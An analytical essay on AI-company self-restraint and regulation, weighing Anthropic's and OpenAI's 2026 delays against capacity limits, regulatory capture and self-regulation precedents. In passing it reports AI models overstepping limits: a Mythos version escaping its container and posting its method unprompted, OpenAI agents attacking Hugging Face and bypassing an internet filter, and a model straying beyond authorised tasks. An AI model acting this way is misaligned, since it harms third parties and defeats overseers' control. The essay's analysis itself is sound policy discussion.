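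Sacks also objects to the likely evaluator, METR, which he says is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". An evaluator working inside every laboratory would see information valuable to any competitor. Townhall tries to support the claim of close ties by tracing money from early Anthropic investors to AI safety groups, and predicts that METR will be chosen as the evaluator. Shared donors are a reason for strict conflict-of-interest rules, but they are not evidence that METR has favoured anyone. A law could also let each company choose from several licensed evaluators.

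Waiting periods would slow the leader most, so a leading company that wanted only to hold back its rivals would be foolish to propose one. Under a 90-day wait, a leader whose new model would double the speed of its research would lose 45 days of progress, while a follower whose model would add only 20 percent would lose 15. The follower would gain 30 days on the leader, and a developer outside the law, which would lose nothing, would gain 45.

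A more suspicious reading is that a waiting period protects the leader. Recursive self-improvement might let a third-place company suddenly overtake the two ahead of it, and a waiting period would make that harder. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can fairly take that to mean today's leaders would keep their lead. Whether the rule protects or handicaps the leader depends on how likely such a sudden overtaking is, which nobody knows.

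**Export controls** best fit the charge that restraint is a way to burden rivals. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them. He also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Chinese developers would bear most of the burden, and American chip companies would lose sales. Anthropic buys chips but does not sell them, so *c* is close to zero.

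Amodei has openly stated the intended effect, writing that good enforcement of the controls would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line that People's Daily Online quotes against him. He wants this because he believes a Chinese lead would endanger the United States and the world. If he is right, the benefit to Anthropic is a side effect of the controls, but if he is wrong, it may be their main effect.

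The controls also support the waiting period, because a leader that agreed to delay each model by 45 days would want some assurance that developers outside the agreement could not take advantage of the delay. The package therefore makes sense as a safety plan, and it also serves Anthropic's interests.

### What interview research found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of how companies influence AI rules, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the companies' control of information.

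The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. Only the last is close to what Sacks describes. The study collected a small number of informed opinions before the companies began to ask for binding tests, and it did not measure whether any company had succeeded in capturing regulation. Still, the experts' worries suggest that captured regulation need not be heavy.

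In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a formal government review of new models before release, and that it had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans. In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, Alberto infers that the rest of the industry was probably left out. He believes the catalyst was Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld because of its skill at hacking. If he is right, Anthropic set the agenda unusually effectively, since its own product caused the alarm. But Trump disliked the plan, and the White House made the review voluntary. Alberto expects companies to feel pressed to take part anyway. Even so, a voluntary review gives an incumbent much less power to burden its competitors than a licence requirement would.

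### Profitable and justified

Defenders of Amodei can point out that his proposals mostly exempt the companies his critics say they would crush. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the November principles apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier. Townhall warns that if approval depends on model size, Anthropic "clears the threshold and startups do not", but a start-up below the threshold would not need approval.

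Lawmakers could spare small companies more reliably by regulating large developers instead of large models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommend this approach, which is common in American finance and insurance. One of their reasons is that thresholds based on computing power go out of date quickly. Under such a rule, a start-up with one unusually large model would be exempt, even if the model were dangerous. Where legislators set the threshold for company size would depend on how they weigh safety against competition, since a lower threshold would leave fewer models untested but burden more challengers.

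Amodei's November proposals weaken part of the charge, because they would leave product liability in place. In September, both Sacks and Townhall had suspected that the companies wanted an approval system to escape that liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so would cost Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, which is harder to interpret. A company that wanted light regulation would not ask for this, but differing state laws add a fixed cost that large companies can spread over more sales.

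A rule can also be good even if it makes money for its sponsor. If a required test prevents a disaster whose damage would far exceed the total cost of compliance, the public should want the test even if Anthropic gains customers from it.

The details of a proposed rule reveal more about its backers' motives than the fact that they asked for regulation. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes how environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal both backed a US policy that pushed new power stations to install scrubbers, which clean the smoke. A simple limit on emissions would have let the stations burn cleaner coal from the West, often at lower cost. Cleaner air was a sound aim, but the choice of method reflected the coal producers' interest.

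AI testing offers a similar choice. Suppose that testing the two companies with revenues of $50 billion and $500 million costs $100 million in total. Under a flat fee, each would pay $50 million. Under a levy proportional to revenue, the large company would pay about $99 million and the small one about $1 million for the same tests. If Anthropic backed the flat fee and lobbied against the levy, that would be much stronger evidence for Sacks's accusation than its call for testing is.

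## The case that companies present unavoidable limits as choices

Sacks's accusation assumes that restraint is a burden and that Anthropic wants its rivals to bear it. A simpler suspicion is that the companies are giving up very little. An AI company may be unable to train or sell its next model yet, or may be able to do so only by taking a risk that no sensible business would take. Customers, investors and lawmakers will think better of the company if it attributes the delay to responsibility than if it admits to a shortage of chips, and people without inside information may be unable to tell which explanation is true.

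The danger a company names can be real and still not be the reason for the delay. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with some costly decisions but says that at other times "their hands are forced" in ways that are not obvious.

### Five limits that look like restraint

AI companies need chips to train models and to run them for customers, and in spring 2026 they did not have enough. On 4 April Anthropic stopped customers from using Claude subscriptions to power outside agent programs such as OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, the head of its programming tool Claude Code, said that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully", according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. A company short of chips cannot offer a much larger model to everybody, so it will pick a few customers, as it would if it thought the model too dangerous for the public.

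More chips don't help if each answer costs more to produce than customers will pay. R&D World cites a report that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, cost about $1 million a day and had earned $2.1 million in total, or about two days' costs. OpenAI closed it in March and said it needed the chips for other work. If it had cited the danger of fake videos instead, the closure would have looked like voluntary restraint.

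Unfinished security work can also delay a model. In its October prospectus, which Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. This appears to be the delay that Amodei presented in November as a higher standard of safety. The company has since fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. That is substantial work, but it also suggests that Anthropic was not ready to start in November. Any company about to spend heavily on a model would want to protect it from theft first.

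Legal exposure matters most after an incident. Once a company's AI agents have broken into someone else's systems, its lawyers will want similar experiments to stop, because a second break-in would be much harder to call unforeseeable. The company will announce the same pause to strengthen its safeguards whether its chief executive is worried about the danger to humanity or only about legal liability.

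Finally, a company that expects its next model to be late or disappointing has to lower investors' expectations, and citing caution looks better than admitting the problem. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both working towards stock market listings, whether the proposed slowdown was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than a year earlier, so Anthropic had no obvious slump to explain away.

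### Telling a limit from a choice

Suppose a company announces a 60-day delay to a training run, but could not have secured its data centre for the first 45 days anyway. It has chosen to give up 15 days. The restraint is only the part of the delay that a company indifferent to safety would not have accepted. Outsiders usually know how long the announced delay is, but have to estimate how much of it such a company would have accepted anyway.

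They can first ask whether the company would have faced the limit anyway. Outages, rationing and unfinished security work in the weeks before an announcement all suggest a large *U*.

A company's behavior after a chip shortage ends also helps show why it restricted a model. If it was only waiting for chips, it will release the full model once it has them, but if it was waiting for safeguards, it will keep some restriction in place until they work.

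Customers notice when a company withholds a finished product it could sell, but a postponed training run is much harder to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date, and that the company's revenue-earning products arrived on schedule. The postponement may still be expensive, but outsiders cannot verify that.

Internal use of a model that a company calls too dangerous to sell is harder to interpret, because whether it is hypocritical depends on the danger. The company can consistently use the model itself if the danger is that criminals will misuse it, but if the danger is that the model will escape control, the company should restrict its own staff as well.

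### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was withholding the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications" and called its release of a much smaller version "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It then released larger versions in stages, including one with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

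None of the five limits explains this delay well. Publishing weights takes almost no computing capacity, since users run the model on their own machines, and OpenAI had no GPT-2 product with running costs to cover. The rival explanation is that OpenAI wanted publicity. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, is still unsure whether the decision was a marketing gimmick, but he leans towards thinking that OpenAI was genuinely worried, because the technology was so new. A laboratory indifferent to safety would probably have published everything at once for the scientific credit, unless it thought that calling the model too dangerous to release would bring it more attention.

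The worry was reasonable at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate. But by August, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. It also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that these replications had made withholding it moot.

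OpenAI kept to its staged plan even after other developers had released larger models, explaining that it wanted to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". A company that was only waiting for an obstacle to clear would not have done this. But the last months of the delay are weak evidence of sacrifice, because by then OpenAI had little to gain from releasing the model, and withholding it did little for the public.

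### Claude Mythos, 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, to let them repair flaws before criminals found them. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) later put the number of organisations at about 150. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

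Anthropic's stated reason was the model's skill at hacking. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, researchers asked an early version to break out of its secure container and contact Sam Bowman, an Anthropic safety researcher. It emailed him and then, unprompted, posted details of its method on public websites.

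In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz took Anthropic's word for the danger. He thought a bluff would quickly backfire because the company had demonstrated numerous bugs and recruited the world's largest technology and cybersecurity firms. According to R&D World, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate (how often the model reports a flaw that does not exist) for its cybersecurity tests, and no comparison with traditional bug-finding tools. Her objections cast doubt on how far Mythos surpassed those tools, but they don't explain why Anthropic would turn away paying customers.

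A shortage of chips might explain why Anthropic initially held Mythos back. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether the talk of danger was "a cover story for a lack of compute". R&D World says scarcity probably influenced the decision, and cites the reliability of Claude's website, which was available 98.73 percent of the time over 90 days, leaving about 27 hours of downtime. Mythos is also larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so it would normally need more computing for each answer. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that new computing deals made the June release possible. The timing fits both this theory and the official explanation equally well, because Anthropic also had stronger cyber safeguards by June.

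Even with too few chips, a company indifferent to safety might have sold Mythos. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one chip running the old model produces 1,000 answers an hour and customers pay 1 cent for each, so the chip earns $10 an hour. If the new model needs five times as much computing, the same chip produces 200 answers an hour. At 8 cents each, those answers earn $16, and the company would earn more by moving chips to the new model and selling to whoever will pay that price. At 3 cents each, they earn only $6, and the company loses nothing by withholding the model. The chip shortage therefore explains why the company didn't release the model cheaply to everyone, but it explains a refusal to sell at any price only if few customers would have paid enough.

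Anthropic served a small group and gave its partners $100 million in credits, an average of about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations. R&D World interprets this as directing scarce capacity to the most valuable business customers. The list of partners doesn't settle whether that interpretation is right, because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are attractive customers and also own much of the software that most needed repair.

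In Anthropic's June release, Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and Anthropic accepted that some legitimate requests would be diverted too. It did not put Mythos 5, which lacked those restrictions, on general sale. Passing requests to a smaller model saves computing power, but a company that mainly wanted to save computing power would have diverted easy questions rather than dangerous ones. So at least part of the restraint outlasted any shortage of computing power.

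Fable 5 also diverted some requests that could help others with distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. That safeguard protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, thinks Anthropic's safety policies are often very good for its business. He believes the company is sincere about safety, and calls this overlap "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". One of his examples is a plan, which Anthropic withdrew after the launch, to make Fable 5 secretly less effective for people building rival frontier models.

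In a post of 21 October, Amodei claimed that holding Mythos back had lost Anthropic much of its lead, and defended nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. But no company sells a model on the day it first works, and even one with no wish to hold Mythos back would have spent some of the four months from February to June on testing and preparation. The June release came nine weeks after the April announcement, so Anthropic probably chose between nine weeks and four months of the delay if capacity was not the obstacle, and less if it was.

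The size of the lead is also uncertain. The technology writer Ramez Naam compared Mythos with other companies' models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and concluded that Mythos had moved Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. If he is right, Anthropic had less to lose than Amodei suggests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, replies that this index has tended to underrate Claude models, so the real lead may be larger.

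Anthropic's own researchers could use the model throughout, which was an important benefit. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the resulting speed-up at about 1.55 times, well below the informal estimates of Anthropic's staff. Internal use is consistent with a fear of criminals using the model, though the email to Bowman makes it harder to defend. Anthropic gave up sales and market position, but its research continued, perhaps faster than before.

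Days after the launch, US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos after Amazon warned them about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Anthropic publicly attributed the interruption to the order and disputed the reasons for it. The company therefore does not present every interruption as its own caution, although it could hardly have hidden a government order for long.

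### OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026

OpenAI's pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt, announced on 18 August, to the reinforcement learning that prepares the company's latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

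On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any other work in which those models used tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

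News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

The rival explanation is that OpenAI had no real alternative. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack by mid-September, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several AI companies. A company that cared only about profit would have stopped the kind of run that had gone wrong, and might well have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too. Businesses buy agents to do a particular job, and an agent that strays into other people's systems is a defective product that could expose its owner to legal action. Selling the model might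 therefore have cost OpenAI more than the sales it lost by shelving it.

The breadth of the September pause is harder to explain this way. A few queries to a chatbot did far less harm than the July attack, and an indifferent company could have repaired the filter and carried on. OpenAI said it was stopping work well beyond the affected run, including internal use, which fits its stated fear that the agents themselves were hard to contain. Its lawyers may also have wanted a broad pause because investigators were already asking questions. The August measures are less informative, because outsiders cannot tell whether they delayed Astra's release.

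### When several causes hold at once

A delay can have more than one cause, though critics and defenders of these companies often argue as if it had only one. Suppose a company will have enough chips in May and good enough safeguards in June, and releases its model in June. In March, it can truthfully give either reason for waiting. But it couldn't have released the model before May anyway, so it sacrifices only the last month for safety. If the chips arrive in July instead, it sacrifices nothing, even though its worries about safety are just as real.

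A company with a capacity shortage may still be giving its real reason for restricting a model, and even if the model is dangerous, the company may have given up nothing by restricting it. There is fairly good evidence of both a shortage and danger in the case of Mythos. I think the shortage reduced what Anthropic gave up through its decision in April, while safeguards shaped what it was willing to sell in June.

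"Unavoidable" is also too strong a word for some of these limits. A company can't run a model on chips it doesn't have, but it can train one behind weak security or sell an agent that exceeds its instructions. Homeland Security Newswire recalls that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. A company that admits it is not ready, and waits, has acted responsibly even if waiting was also in its interest.

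The cause of Anthropic's restraint still matters for predicting what the company will do next. Restraint caused by a chip shortage will end when the chips arrive, and Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to renting more. If it still holds back general releases once it has spare capacity, the shortage will no longer be a plausible explanation.

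## The case that self-regulation holds off stricter law

Even restraint that costs a company a great deal can leave the public worse protected if it persuades lawmakers that they need not act. Economists call this pre-emption, but in American politics that word also means a federal law overriding state laws, so "forestalling" is a clearer name for self-regulation that makes a public law less likely or weaker. Sacks thinks the companies want a law that hurts their competitors, while the critics who accuse them of forestalling think they would rather have no strict law.

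### The critics' case for law

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere, but does not say the same of Altman or Musk. He criticizes Amodei for trusting the AI industry to regulate itself. He argues that the September proposals all suit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay selling shares to the public.

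Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also sees a problem with pay. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator with the same skills, working among Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that, would eventually apply to join them. Evaluators could earn as much as the staff, but he thinks the money would then come from people with a stake in Anthropic. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

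A public agency would have some of the same trouble, since governments seldom match the industry's salaries. But its authority would come from law, so a company couldn't end it by withdrawing an invitation.

Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw the organisation's recommendation on the ethics of AI, welcomes a slowdown but suspects that Amodei's proposals could be "an effort to preempt government regulation" as pressure for it grows in Congress and among the public. She asks who would choose the evaluators, and why an industry-controlled body should make decisions that affect everybody. She would prefer the government to call the slowdown itself and use the time to build an independent oversight institution. Trump has asked companies to give officials access to their models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. Ramos says that assessing a model so quickly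 would take massive public expertise, which the government would first have to pay for.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules," Sanders said in the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal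 Agency*.

MeriTalk also reports a complaint from Sanders's office that AI companies had promised to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but had taken no "meaningful steps" to keep that promise. The complaint was too sweeping, since OpenAI had already halted part of its training in August, and Anthropic's delay has since made it harder to defend.

Lawmakers can be unclear about the terms too. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court might apply that wording to models already on sale. The lawmakers' press release describes the ban more narrowly, as covering AI that exceeds people across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Companies can change their own promises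 quickly, which lets them fix bad wording but also lets them abandon good commitments.

### What a company must offer to prevent a law

The critics assume that voluntary restraint reduces the demand for law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) works out when it would. The paper compares a political campaign to a new competitor entering a market. Campaigning is expensive, so people do it only if they expect to gain more than they spend. In this model, a company keeps its opponents out of politics by making them better off through voluntary restraint, whereas in the usual models it keeps a competitor out by making entry less rewarding.

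Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens, and organising to get it would cost them 30. Complying would cost the company 60, but it could instead voluntarily provide protection worth 70 at a cost of 35.

| | Citizens | Company |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizens organise and get the law** | 100 − 30 = 70 | −60 |
| **Company acts voluntarily and no law comes** | 70 | −35 |

Citizens get 70 whether or not they organise, so they have no reason to do so. The company saves 25, and it could make citizens prefer not to organise by offering them slightly more than 70.

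Citizens are no worse off because they can still campaign. If the company offered only 60, they would organise and get 70 after expenses. They have 30 less protection than the law would have given them, but they have avoided spending 30 to win it.

This result covers only the people who would have organised. Suppose people in other countries would gain 50 from the American law and 35 from the voluntary measure. If American citizens accept the company's offer, people abroad end up 15 worse off than under the law, and they have no say. This omission is serious for AI because an escaped agent can do damage anywhere.

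The company can also offer less protection if its opponents find it costly to organise. If organising cost them 60, protection worth 40 would be enough, and if it cost them 90, protection worth 10 would be enough. The company might therefore spend less by making campaigning harder than by making its product safer.

Maxwell and colleagues found some support for their model in records of toxic chemical releases. They treated rising membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that it led companies to reduce their releases. This is evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation, but not that the reductions prevented stricter law. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other reasons for a company to cut pollution voluntarily, including avoiding boycotts, future liability or frequent inspections. A company may also hope to encourage tighter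 standards that raise its rivals' costs, which is Sacks's theory and would make stricter law more likely.

### If the company withdraws

The citizens in the example are relying on a promise, and they will be worse off if the company breaks it. If the figures are spread evenly over ten years, the law would be worth 10 a year to citizens and the voluntary measure is worth 7. If the company drops the measure after three years, citizens have received 21. They can still spend 30 on organising and get seven years of the law, worth 70. That leaves them with 61, which is 9 less than if they had organised for the law at the start.

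A later campaign will probably cost more than 30, because frightening incidents fade from the news and interested legislators leave office. If organising costs 80 by then, campaigning for seven years of the law is no longer worthwhile, and citizens end up with only 21. The company has spent 10.5 instead of the 60 the law would have cost it.

If a later campaign would still cost only 30, however, the company should keep its promise, because withdrawing would bring on the law. Seven years under the law would cost the company 42, compared with 24.5 for continuing the voluntary measure. The promise is therefore credible while the threat of a law lasts, but a successful voluntary measure tends to disperse the people who made that threat.

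Citizens may expect this. If they think there is an even chance that the company will withdraw after three years and no law will follow, its offer is worth 45.5 to them on average, so they will organise at once. A company that means to keep its promise therefore gains by making it hard to break.

Waiting can do harm even if the company is honest. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the Review of Economic Studies, models how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts affect one another over time. It concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Amodei fears a disastrous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months, and a legislature can easily spend that long waiting to see whether voluntary measures work.

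### Forestalling a law while asking for one

Amodei could reply that he is asking for a law. Karpf and Ramos wrote in September, before he published his five principles for legislation, which would give the government much of the power they found missing. A company that wanted to keep the public calm would also be unwise to warn of catastrophe. If Amodei's warnings raised the value of a law to citizens from 100 to 150, the company would have to provide protection worth 120, instead of 70, to hold off the law.

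Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI likes many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports his complaint that the company's lobbyists have promoted only one bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden certain state AI laws and limited the government's ability to block dangerous models that did not pose imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

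This is a fairer test than Sacks's dare, because Anthropic could pass it without falling behind its rivals. The test would help identify a company that wants to avoid a strict law, but not one that wants to burden its competitors, since a company with that motive might support the bill too.

A law can also relieve political pressure without doing much else. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that Amodei's proposal would therefore let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. Casar responded to the November essay that blog posts are nice but "laws are better", though Westover and Sheffield's objection suggests that this depends on the law.

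Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, gives a different reason to doubt that voluntary agreements forestall regulation. Earlier economists had treated agreements between government and industry as a way to head off a real threat of regulation. In Lyon's more general model, such agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible. In that case, the agreement would not be what prevented the tax.

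That may describe Washington in 2026. Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight, and the Los Angeles Times considered the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Suppose the citizens in the example think a campaign has only a 40 percent chance of success. Its expected benefit falls from 100 to 40, which leaves 10 after the cost of organising, so a voluntary measure worth 10 is enough to stop them from campaigning. At 30 percent or less, the company doesn't need to offer anything.

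An AI company that makes major sacrifices under those conditions probably has another motive, or is worried about lawmakers elsewhere or in the future. It has some reason to worry. Ramos notes that other states are following California, and the Los Angeles Times reports that potential 2028 presidential candidates have rushed to release plans for AI.

Voluntary measures can also make a law easier to pass. Once the company in the example is paying 35 voluntarily, the law would cost it only 25 more, so the company has less reason to lobby against it. But citizens would gain only 30 more from the law, which barely covers the cost of organising, so the result depends on whether the company or the citizens give up first.

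### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary measures reduce the demand for law. They ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental regulation, responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped with the study of activists.

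Relatively modest programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter government rules, even though activists and officials follow the subject more closely than voters do. Malhotra's explanation, in an article for Stanford GSB (2019), is that companies try to signal that they are solving the problem themselves, so that the public need not invest in onerous regulation.

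These experiments measure how people react to a programme, but not how a bill fares in a legislature. In real politics, a company's opponents would be telling the same voters and officials that the programme was a sham. The experiments also concern environmental programmes, and people satisfied with a modest cut in pollution might not be satisfied with a modest cut in the risk of losing control of AI. Still, the results are direct evidence for the step that critics usually take for granted.

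The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If AI works the same way, Anthropic's training delay should do little to reduce the demand for a law, because Anthropic acted alone. The White House Accord, which several leading companies signed, should do more, even if it requires less of each company. A company that mainly wanted to forestall regulation would therefore focus on getting its rivals to join a modest agreement.

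Such an agreement is hard to maintain. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company is then tempted to let the others do the work.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company, since most of the public did not distinguish between them. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

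The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no required level of pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that using less paper in its offices could be enough for a company to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Frontier safety frameworks give AI companies similar freedom to decide which capabilities will trigger which safeguards.

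King and Lenox compared members of the programme with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that US law requires. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

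Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. So were large and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they are cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

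They also consider the innocent explanation that members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after Responsible Care began. But the faster decline came from non-members, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, it protected individual members from pressure, much as self-regulation can protect a whole industry from stricter law.

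Responsible Care did not keep Congress from acting, however. The industry was developing the programme around the time Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, observe that the programme had much in common with what the law eventually required. Companies had to list their hazardous chemicals, consider how a catastrophic accident might happen and carry out a plan to prevent one. The similarity could mean that the programme gave Congress a practical model, that it encouraged Congress to require plans when it could have set stricter limits, or both. The second effect would still count as forestalling stricter law.

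The *Duke Chronicle* article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry had by then replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. A weak programme can therefore improve, but this one took more than a decade to do so.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The institute inspects its members' plants and grades them. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute was highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

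King and Lenox use Rees's work to explain why the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations did better than Responsible Care. The institute had fewer companies to deal with, and government regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice the institute gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and once the commission responded by ordering a shutdown. The institute could be fairly gentle with its members because they knew the commission would be harsher.

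The utilities also had financial reasons to cooperate. They buy property insurance from a mutual company they jointly own, which considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums. A bad grade can therefore cost a utility money even if the regulator takes no action. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must also help pay for an accident at any one reactor if the damages exceed its owner's liability insurance.

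Suppose four AI companies had to share equally the damages from an accident at any of them, and company B had a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Company A's share of the expected damages from B would be $250 million a year, so A would gladly pay a few million dollars to have B's safety inspected.

The nuclear industry had all these conditions at the same time, so its record doesn't reveal how much each of them contributed.

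### Which of these conditions AI has

| Condition | US nuclear power | US frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Yes | Yes, but others are close behind |
| Limited competition | Yes | No |
| Inspectors with inside access | Yes | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised it, but access is incomplete |
| A regulator that can inspect every company and stop its work | Yes | No |
| Insurance that depends on inspections | Yes | No comparable industry scheme |
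| Shared liability for accidents | Yes | No |

AI companies share a reputation, because a disaster at one would probably bring stricter law for all. But chemical companies shared one too, and King and Lenox warn that a trade association with a reputation to protect can work on public perception without fixing the underlying problem.

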